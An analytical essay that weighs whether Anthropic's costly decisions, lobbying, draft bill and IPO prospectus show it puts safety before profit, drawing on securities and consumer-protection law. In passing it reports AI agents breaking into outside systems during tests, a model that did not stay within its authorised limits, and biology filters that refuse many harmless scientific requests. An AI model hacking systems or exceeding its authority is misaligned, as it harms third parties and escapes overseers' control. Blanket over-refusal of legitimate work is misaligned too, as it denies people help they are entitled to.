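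Now suppose the act also helps the lab sell its products, so that a safety-first lab would do it 80% of the time and a profit-first lab 60% of the time. The safety-first lab is only a third more likely to do it, so the doubter should raise the probability they give to the lab being safety-first from 20% to 25%.

He can easily read too much into several costly acts. If the lab makes three sacrifices of the first kind and he treats them as independent, he multiplies his odds by six three times and reaches 54 to 1 that the lab is safety-first. But suppose that one profit-first lab in ten decides to build a reputation for caution, and that those labs make all three sacrifices while other profit-first labs make none. The chance that a profit-first lab makes all three is then 10%, not the 0.1% he gets by assuming independence. If the three also go together in a safety-first lab, the chance there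 is still 60%, so the second and third sacrifices add no evidence and he should multiply by six only once.

| What the doubter sees | Multiply the odds by | Chance the lab puts safety first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 20% |
| One act that also helps sales | 1.33 | 25% |
| One costly act | 6 | 60% |
| Three costly acts, wrongly treated as independent | 216 | 98% |
| Three costly acts with one cause | 6 | 60% |

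Real decisions fall somewhere between the last two rows. Amodei's nine decisions are not nine independent pieces of evidence, since two follow from his view of the Chinese government and two others from his wish for regulation. He also picked them from everything Anthropic did in a year, just as Calvin picked his. Almost any large company could list nine expensive good deeds, so the number of decisions matters less than how likely a profit-first lab would have been to make each one.

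### Four months without Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners could use them, for cyber defence. Amodei said it would have been "much more economically rational" to release the model to everyone.

He gave no dollar figure, but said that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead that was only several months long to begin with. By October, Constantin reports, Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. That kind of lead doesn't last, so the months when nobody else had such a model were probably valuable.

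A profit-first lab might also have delayed releasing Mythos. If criminals had used the model to rob banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and angry governments shortly before it sold shares to the public. Giving partners early access to a model too dangerous for general release is also good advertising, and some of those partners might become large customers. Anthropic could keep using the model in its own research, so the delay may have hurt its sales more than its research.

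The fear of governments was realistic. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The best evidence for Amodei is that much of the benefit of the delay went to people who weren't paying for it. He says many companies used the time to secure their systems before models with such abilities became widely available. A company that only wanted publicity could have gotten it by delaying a few weeks. But a company afraid of lawsuits might have waited for the same safeguards. Internal records of the release decision would help show whether the motive was safety or fear of lawsuits. They would support Amodei if the release date moved whenever the safeguards fell behind schedule, and count against him if it moved when a rival was about to launch something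 similar.

### Annoying the biologists

Anthropic's models refuse many questions about biology, including harmless ones from working scientists, because the company wants to miss almost none of the dangerous requests. Amodei says that the company has seen worrying results in trials of how much its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and that it has blocked possible attempts to misuse them for that purpose.

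A hypothetical example shows why filtering dangerous requests is expensive. Suppose a million biology requests include 100 dangerous ones. A filter that catches 90 of them might also block 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. A stricter filter that catches 99 might block 5%, or about 50,000. The stricter filter stops nine more dangerous requests but also blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, which annoys the scientists who sent them.

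Those scientists are customers in a field Anthropic wants to serve. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, says they joke about how restrictive the filters are. He also says rivals sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive.

Strict filters may serve Anthropic as insurance, since a single attack made with Claude's help might destroy the company. But rivals run the same risk, and if Amodei describes them accurately, some have chosen to filter less and use it as a selling point to customers, who were paying for looser filters. Anthropic may have more to lose than its rivals because its reputation depends on safety, but its customers still have little reason to pay for this protection.

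The filters also suggest that Anthropic believes its own warnings about biological weapons, which David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has cited as an example of sensationalism. A company that exaggerated the danger for headlines would have had little reason to keep filters that drove biologists away. Of everything on Amodei's list, this should probably persuade a doubter most, though it rests largely on his own account of what rivals do.

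### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic willingly supplied the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Claude was running on classified networks. But in February 2026 Amodei refused for a week to give way in a dispute over how the military could use the company's AI. The Trump administration then announced that the entire federal government would stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Nonzero, a newsletter that was sceptical of Amodei.

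The agreement itself was a small loss. It was worth about $100 million a year, less than 1.5% of the $7 billion annual revenue run rate that Amodei (2025) gave in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. The larger danger was that a hostile administration would keep punishing the company or scare away its other customers. Amodei says the stance could have seriously damaged Anthropic's future, and that seems right. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) discusses a later court ruling in the dispute with the department, but Amodei could not have counted on the courts when he refused.

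The dispute also made him popular. Nonzero describes him as going from "mere prominence" to hero status by Friday evening among civil libertarians, opponents of militarism, people worried about AI and people who dislike Donald Trump. Many of them buy software or might apply for a job at Anthropic. But when the government made its threats, no one could know how much this popularity would help the company, and a company that only wanted to protect its revenue would have had good reason to settle quietly.

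The refusal is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders will take commercial risks for a principle. It is weaker evidence about whether they would delay a dangerous model, because the dispute was about what a customer could do with Claude. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

### China, sales and chips

Anthropic refuses to sell its services to companies controlled from China, even when they operate through other countries. In 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic was the only frontier company to do this and was giving up "significant short-term revenue". He said much the same in 2026, but gave no figure either time.

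The obvious commercial reason for refusing to serve Chinese companies is to make it harder for rivals to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Amodei says distillation is generally not a major commercial threat. But according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models*, he also thinks it helps Chinese developers close the gap with the American frontier. These views are a little hard to reconcile, since Anthropic sells access to frontier models. The policy also pleases politicians in Washington who want a hard line on China.

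Applying the rule to subsidiaries in third countries counts in Anthropic's favour. If the company had wanted only a patriotic gesture, it could have banned customers in China and quietly kept selling to their branches in Singapore.

Anthropic's support for export controls on chips has an even clearer commercial benefit, because the controls deprive Chinese competitors of hardware they need. But the policy also annoys companies that Anthropic depends on. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that Amodei had quarrelled publicly with Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and complained of an "outrageous lie". Amodei says he wants democracies to negotiate with China about AI safety from a position of strength.

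Two facts help to separate these explanations. First, OpenAI also competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the same controls, but according to thezvi it has been dropping its support for them. That suggests the controls are not simply good for any American lab. Second, in July 2026 Amodei opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He said a ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. If Anthropic's China policy were only meant to weaken its rivals, Anthropic should have wanted the ban. However, several technology companies had already signed a letter defending open-weight models, so opposing the ban took little courage.

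The sales policy and the chip policy both come from Amodei's fear of what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI, so a doubter should count them as little more than one act. They are also evidence of that fear more than of caution about Anthropic's own models, since someone with a very strong fear of this kind might even want Anthropic to develop AI faster.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has made costly choices too. In August 2026 it disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks and tightened security after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). In September it paused training its latest models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). That month it also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra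 model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

Each of these pauses delayed work that OpenAI hoped to sell. But by August its agents had already broken into another company's computers. A profit-first lab would also have stopped then, if only to find out what had happened and avoid another lawsuit. The pauses look more like reactions to an incident than precautions.

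The shelved release is better evidence, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had the model. But the decision could also have been commercial. A business that asks an agent to tidy its files doesn't want it to get into the payroll system, so a model that exceeds its authority is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Mythos was different because the worry was that it would do what its users asked and that other people would be harmed as a result.

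But Anthropic delayed Mythos and then sold it, while OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so anyone who gives Anthropic credit for the delay should give OpenAI some credit too. The pauses and the dropped release all followed a summer of incidents with badly controlled agents, so they too should count for much less than three separate sacrifices would.

### Lobbying as sacrifice or strategy

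A company that asks the government to regulate it may be accepting a burden for the public's sake. It may also want rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. Economists associate the second motive with "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets regulation to serve its interests.

Anthropic's record on state AI bills is mixed. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to stop the state from penalising developers before a catastrophe happened. After the legislature made some of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic took no official position on New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill, while the legislature was debating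 it in 2025. Jack Clark, the co-founder who runs Anthropic's policy work, worried publicly that it was too broad. The company welcomed the law after the governor signed it.

Anthropic was bolder about California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* describes Anthropic as the only major AI company to support the bill openly. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

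This hurt Anthropic politically. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025), the Trump administration saw Anthropic as a drag on its plans, and Amodei was in Washington in December 2025 trying to repair relations. The direct cost of SB 53 was probably small, because Anthropic already published a safety policy. But a law that makes rivals do the same is also what someone who believed in a race to the top would ask for.

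### Sacks's accusation

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Clark, based on a talk at a Berkeley conference. He had made the charge more carefully that May on the podcast *All-In*, saying that loss of control over AI and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic was hyping them far beyond the evidence and must have an agenda. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which openly supports him, follows the argument into August 2026. By then he was calling the idea of a federal body to test models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences.

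The argument behind the charge is reasonable. Suppose a new law costs every AI developer $50 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is less than 1% of revenue for a company with $7 billion and 10% for one with $500 million. A start-up with $20 million can't pay it and has to close. The large company can sincerely complain about the paperwork and still end up better off because it has fewer competitors.

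Amodei answered that SB 53 exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. The exemption is a good reply to the concern about the start-up that would have to close. The point about customers is weaker, because regulatory capture would hurt companies that train competing models, not those that build products on Claude. The exemption also doesn't help a rival that has just passed $500 million and pays the 10%.

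The two men argued again in August 2026. Amodei said that Silicon Valley treats all regulation as capture, while people elsewhere often see it as a limit on corporate power. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* recounts Sacks's reply that rich industries often persuade governments to write the rules they want. Regulation can limit corporate power, and companies can also shape it to suit themselves, so neither general claim shows what Anthropic is doing. The details of the rules it asks for are more useful evidence, especially whether they would restrain Anthropic when it wanted to release a model.

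In June 2026, Anthropic called for compulsory independent testing of the most powerful models and for government authority to block or delay dangerous ones, according to Quartz (2026). It also urged Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. The government might use the power to block models first against Anthropic's own best model, so the company was probably not trying only to burden others.

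### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to a few congressional offices. Like the private notes of OpenAI's founders, the draft was useful evidence because outsiders weren't supposed to see it yet.

The draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that would do over $1 billion of damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting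 of critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

Advocates of AI safety were furious about Anthropic's bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. He thought it might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, and that it seemed to put business interests ahead of safety. thezvi, replying to Anthropic, complained that the attack on Hugging Face would have triggered nothing in the bill, because it killed nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage.

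Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft as the June proposals put into legal language and said it didn't include everything the company wanted. He said the damage thresholds came straight from California law. He wanted a court involved so that officials couldn't abuse the power to halt a model, but agreed that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses that power. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally, which even thezvi counts as a big improvement. Stanciuc reported that the company would rewrite part of the draft (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

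The defence of the thresholds is accurate but incomplete. Obernolte and Trahan had used the same figures in a draft that June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Their draft used the figures to define the risks that a developer had to plan for and publish, whereas Anthropic's used them to decide when the government could act. A building code may tell architects to plan for a fire that could kill 50 people, but a fire brigade shouldn't have to prove that such a fire is imminent before it can act.

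Sacks attacked the same bill from the other side. He said it would treat too many models as frontier systems and hurt start-ups, according to iXBT, a Russian technology site. Both sets of critics could be right, since a bill can burden small developers and also make it hard to stop the large ones. Such a bill would be a good example of regulatory capture, not a fair compromise. But few start-ups come near the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework's rules would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion.

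Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered. He thought it gave auditors better access than the FRONTIER Act did, but was weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write new rules. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he added that even someone who takes safety seriously might weaken those powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. Anthropic has obvious grounds for such distrust after its year with the Trump administration, though it also has an obvious interest in being hard to shut down.

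In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) argues for a stricter standard. He says that people who build a technology that might kill everyone, on the grounds that they can't stop the race alone, must do everything in their power to change the circumstances. By that standard, Anthropic should be asking for the law that would let it stop, not just proposing more than its rivals do. The leaked draft contained nothing to slow the whole industry down. Cimino said that Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new for the company to have decided whether or how to turn them into law.

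How much the draft should count against Anthropic depends mainly on Bullock's point. Suppose one costly act had left the doubter 60% confident that Anthropic puts safety first. If he thinks a safety-first lab would circulate a bill like this 20% of the time and a profit-first lab 60% of the time, his confidence should fall to 33%. If he thinks distrust of the president would lead a safety-first lab to do it 40% of the time, his confidence should fall only to 50%.

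## What labs tell investors, lawmakers and the public

On 26 October 2026, ten days after Politico published the draft bill, Anthropic addressed a third audience, investors, by publishing its prospectus (S-1). A company files this disclosure document with the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, while people who feel misled by a chief executive's essay can usually only complain, so a company has good reason to include only claims it can defend in a prospectus.

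Anthropic first submitted the document privately on 1 June and revised it five times before publishing it, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. During a private review like this, SEC staff may ask a company to support its claims or say more about its risks, but they don't vouch for the final document.

### Ninety-three pages of risks

Anthropic's founders say in a letter to prospective shareholders that they started the company "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. "In large part" leaves room for other reasons. In that statement, the founders tell investors that they care about safety, but not that safety takes priority over profit.

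Anthropic's IPO filing has 93 pages of risks out of 335, while SpaceX's has 38 pages of them. The length alone shows little, because companies going public commonly list a great many risks, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Courts are also more lenient about a forecast that turns out wrong if the company attached specific warnings to it, so lawyers like to include every risk they can think of.

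Some individual warnings are more revealing. Anthropic tells investors that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It adds that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Although the company markets itself as careful, it also admits that the effects of regular use on people's mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour are "not yet fully understood", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

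These warnings mostly match what Anthropic says in public about the kinds of danger, but match less well on how likely the danger is. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. In the filing, Anthropic says that advanced AI "could" pose existential risks, particularly if people misuse it or let it act with high autonomy. Both statements can be true, but few readers would guess from "could" alone that the chief executive has put the chance as high as 25%.

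thezvi concludes that Anthropic is playing the danger down "quite a lot". He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats the problem of aligning AI as a routine one. He thinks Anthropic also plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety, because it wants to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company.

Reuters journalists who saw a draft in September had nearly the opposite reaction. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, wrote that few companies, if any, had ever warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction. Although the prospectus is alarming compared with those of other companies, it is mild compared with Amodei's own estimate. Only the comparison with Amodei's estimate bears on honesty, because the question is whether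 Anthropic gives everyone the same account.

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic tries to attract business customers by emphasising how careful it is. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei said in December 2025 that the company's commercial success follows from its goal of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can control and understand. The September draft expressed a similar faith that "the market will reward" trustworthy AI.

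Anthropic also told investors in the draft that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that safety had to compete with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds, according to Wang and Soni. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the published version warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" without similar constraints. So Anthropic accepts that safety and profit can conflict, and a claim to prioritize safety would be meaningless if they couldn't. These disclosures slightly weaken thezvi's complaint about costs, but admitting that caution could be expensive doesn't commit Anthropic to paying for it.

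The draft didn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety. That month, Wang and Soni report, the company had said publicly that safety work took up about 6% of its research computing in one week it sampled in July. A company can put safety first and still devote a small share of its resources to it. An airline that puts safety first spends more on fuel than on inspections, but it grounds a plane that fails one. Disclosing the spending would still help investors judge how expensive Anthropic's caution is, and a wrong figure in a prospectus would have legal consequences.

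### AI that helps build its successor

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned the public that full self-improvement, in which AI designs and trains its own successors, might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. The company called for an industry-wide pause (Fortune, 2026) while disclosing that its engineers were already shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

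According to Mint, Anthropic's prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps build the next, which may give the company a competitive advantage. The writer thezvi interprets "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Max Tegmark accuses Anthropic's leaders of hypocrisy for warning the public of uncontrollable systems while boasting "in private" to investors about self-improvement. "In private" is unfair, at least about the prospectus, which anyone could read. Anthropic also repeated its warnings there. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that the company told investors that using AI in research may make its models advance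 faster than its ability to make them safe. CBS News reports that Anthropic also warned that models could pass on hard-to-detect flaws to later models.

Tegmark is right about the emphasis. Anthropic presented self-improvement as a reason to pause in June and also as a reason to buy shares in October. A company can consistently believe that something is good for its business and dangerous for the world, as roughly anyone who joins a race they fear does. But if thezvi reads the filing correctly, legislators should give the most weight to the claim that Anthropic will lose without self-improvement, because a company that believes this will find it very hard to stop on its own.

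### Pacing

In his September essay, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. In the draft prospectus that month, according to Wang and Soni, Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends on new models and that no company can stay at the frontier without a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay.

thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the industry does. The essay contained the same conditions. But on the first day of trading, Amodei pledged to take "as long as is necessary" over safety, with no condition about other companies. Someone who bought shares relying on the prospectus and then heard the pledge had two different accounts of what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

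A lab that sells shares has to consider its investors as well as the public when it decides to slow down, so the order of events also matters. Anthropic announced the price of its shares on 18 November, Amodei made the pledge on the 19th, and on the 30th he announced a delay to the next model and a hold on general releases of new frontier models. More than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue had come from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, so a long hold would matter to shareholders. If Anthropic had decided on the hold before it sold the shares, it should probably have told the buyers, but if it decided afterwards, it had no decision to disclose at the time of the sale.

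### Who holds the votes

Anthropic has five classes of shares. The table follows the accounts in the Los Angeles Times and by thezvi.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| F | The seven founders, who share a single share | 50.1% on ordinary matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors |
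| N | Google, Amazon and a public benefit fund | None, until the holder sells the share and it becomes Class A |
| E | Employees, mostly in proportion to shares they have pledged to charity | Special matters only |

The founders' share keeps its power until about three years after fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic. thezvi expects the trust to run the company after that, but thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

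The prospectus openly discloses all this. Executives who cut back on safety can often blame their shareholders, but Anthropic's founders will not have that excuse on any matter that goes to an ordinary vote. They could still blame customers, lenders or competitors, but if they put revenue first, it will be largely their own choice.

### Whether the warnings are good for business

Some people think the labs' warnings about AI are a sales pitch. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says the big labs' calls for caution seem meant to win favour with investors before share sales and the US midterm elections. He says the labs build "a wall or a moat" against smaller rivals by presenting themselves as the safest bet.

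Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says talk of extinction also benefits the companies by drawing attention away from harms that are already happening, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, notes that the companies haven't asked for more oversight from that centre and want to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors. Anthropic replied that it has called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

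Labs could gain all of these benefits even if their warnings were sincere. A dentist who warns her patients about sugar can also attract more patients by doing so. To show that the labs' warnings are insincere, a critic would need evidence that they follow the labs' interests rather than their beliefs, for instance that labs give stronger warnings to audiences who reward them.

Anthropic's prospectus is a rough test of whether the company expresses fear of AI to attract investors. If that fear attracts them, Anthropic should have emphasized it in the document it wrote for them. If thezvi is right, it instead toned down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices. That would be evidence against the idea that the fear is a pitch to investors. It would fit a company that is afraid but wants investors to be a little less afraid, which is not entirely honest either. Lawyers may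 also have removed anything that sounded like a promise.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, believes as firmly as Amodei does that AI is dangerous. But he told the Associated Press that AI companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act on that danger.

### The share sale and the MisAnthropic statement

Anthropic and its founders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the sale the largest public offering in history. A separate private sale, to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, was to bring in another $26 billion. The founders sold more than 23 million of the shares in the public offering, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. This shows that they want money, but they had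 never denied that and had disclosed that they would sell.

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement called "MisAnthropic". The center wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control, of undercutting its own safety pledges, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

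At least 80 people had signed by then. Besides Tegmark, The National names the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Tristan Harris, who runs the Center for Humane Technology. Mint adds the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Glashow, a physicist, along with Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Their agreement about Anthropic is striking because some of them want AI to slow down and others want it to speed up, but they may agree for opposite reasons. Babuschkin's company also competes with Anthropic, and Glashow's work in physics doesn't give him special knowledge of how Anthropic decides on releases.

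The first accusation is accurate, and Anthropic's prospectus supports it. But because Anthropic disclosed both the race and the danger, the accusation shows recklessness more than dishonesty. The second is also accurate about the promise to pause. Mint says the group accuses Anthropic of stepping back "quietly". That word doesn't fit the February 2026 change, which a co-founder explained to Time the same day.

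The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while supporting stronger oversight in public. This criticism is half right. Anthropic did ask for amendments to one California bill, but it openly backed another and says it argued for a stronger version.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. Three weeks earlier, it had declined to answer the Los Angeles Times because the SEC's quiet-period rules limit what a company may say around a share sale, so its silence isn't an admission.

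### A letter to Congress

Anthropic also had to explain to Congress how Claude had hacked into outsiders' systems during tests. It wrote in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". According to thezvi, it later walked the letter back.

The sentence shows how a company can mislead people without lying. Someone at Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly, which explains how Claude could reach strangers' computers but not why it broke into them. The setup error and the model's behavior can both be part of the explanation, but "rather than" suggests that the first rules out the second. A legislator could have concluded that Anthropic had a problem with its settings but not with its model.

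Whoever wrote that explanation may have believed it, since engineers who find a badly configured test naturally blame the configuration. But Anthropic also had an interest in blaming it, because customers can forgive a mistake in a test more easily than a model that hacks people. The company's retraction counts in its favour, as does Amodei's later admission that it could have handled the matter better. By October it was citing the incidents to investors as an example of autonomous AI producing unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Investors therefore received a fuller explanation than Congress did at first.

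The leaked draft bill followed a similar course. Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi denies that the draft met that test. Anthony Cimino, the company's lobbyist, then promised to change the language on state law "to better match the intentions" of Anthropic's published framework. In doing so, he came close to conceding that a few congressional offices had seen something different from what the public had. Because Anthropic offered the correction after a leak, this case is weaker evidence of whether the company would have noticed the mismatch by itself.

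The law requires little of letters like this one. Making a materially false statement in a congressional investigation is a federal crime only if done knowingly and wilfully, so a sincere letter slanted in the sender's favour is legal.

### Untrue statements and half-truths

Investors get much more protection. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated a material fact when it took effect, or left out one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with care.

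A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The Supreme Court said in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that such a fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information.

Suppose a lab truthfully writes in its prospectus, "Our safety team reviews every model before release," but executives overruled the team four times last year. Readers will assume that a review can stop a release. If investors would care that it often can't, the lab has broken the law. Section 11 therefore covers lying and much of what philosophers call misleading.

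In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis. For example, a company might say it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer. When Anthropic writes that it believes the market will reward trustworthy AI, the legal question would be whether it really believes that and whether it is hiding facts that undermine the belief. Anthropic has a good defence, because it told investors in the same draft that the returns on safety were unclear.

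What executives say in essays and interviews falls under the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Investors who sue under that rule must show that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless about the truth. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the rule's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure silence. The Court compared silence to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

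The risk of human extinction may hardly count as material under securities law, because the law protects people's interests as investors. thezvi jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. No other investment would pay out either, so an investor choosing between Anthropic and another company has little financial reason to care whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 25%, even though that fact matters most to them as a human being.

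### When a slogan is too vague to be false

Courts call a statement "puffery" when it is so vague or so plainly promotional that no reasonable investor would rely on it. They often treat statements about ethics this way. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 for breaking its ethics code, shareholders sued because the company had promoted the code in public. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, reasoning that such a code describes what a company aspires to. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), another appeals court similarly rejected a claim over a health insurer's general statements that it took compliance with the law seriously.

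The closest parallel to "safety comes first" is a sentence Goldman Sachs used to put in its reports: "Our clients' interests always come first." Shareholders argued that the bank had sold clients investments while it had serious conflicts of interest. A trial judge refused to dismiss the sentence as puffery. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that courts should consider how generic such a statement is when deciding whether it affected the share price. In 2023 an appeals court decided that the shareholders couldn't sue as a group, largely because the statement was so generic, and the courts never established whether it was true.

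Massey Energy, a mining company, repeatedly told investors that safety was a priority and published low accident rates. These claims mattered to investors because accidents can close a mine. In 2010 an explosion at one of Massey's mines in West Virginia killed 29 people. In 2012 a federal judge refused to treat the company's statements as puffery, meaning claims too vague for investors to rely on, and the case later settled for $265 million.

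A court might take a safety claim by Anthropic more seriously than a computer company's ethics code, since safety is central to Anthropic's marketing. But Amodei's phrase "as long as is necessary" is vague enough that the company would have a good defense. A claim that pretraining was delayed by six weeks can be checked, and the company could face legal trouble if it were false.

Labs have a bad incentive to keep their safety promises vague. The public can only hold a lab to a precise promise, with a threshold and a date, but those are also the promises that create legal risk. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a lab to say only that safety comes first.

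### Customers and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, judges deception by a test it set out in 1983. A company is deceptive if what it says or leaves out is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC looks at the overall impression, so a literally true advertisement can be deceptive, and the agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

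The FTC's standard for deception is closer to the ordinary idea of misleading someone than most of securities law is. The FTC also presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material. If a lab advertised that it never releases a model before testing is complete, but sometimes did, the FTC would have a fairly easy case. A case against the claim "We care more about safety than our rivals" would be much harder, because the FTC would need to decide what would make it false.

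The remedies for deceiving users can be mild. In 2011 the FTC charged Google with deceiving users about privacy, and Google settled. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. In 2012 it accused Google of breaching the privacy of people who used Apple's Safari browser, and Google paid $22.5 million for violating the first settlement. The Los Angeles Times describes the penalty as a record at the time. Google admitted no wrongdoing in either case.

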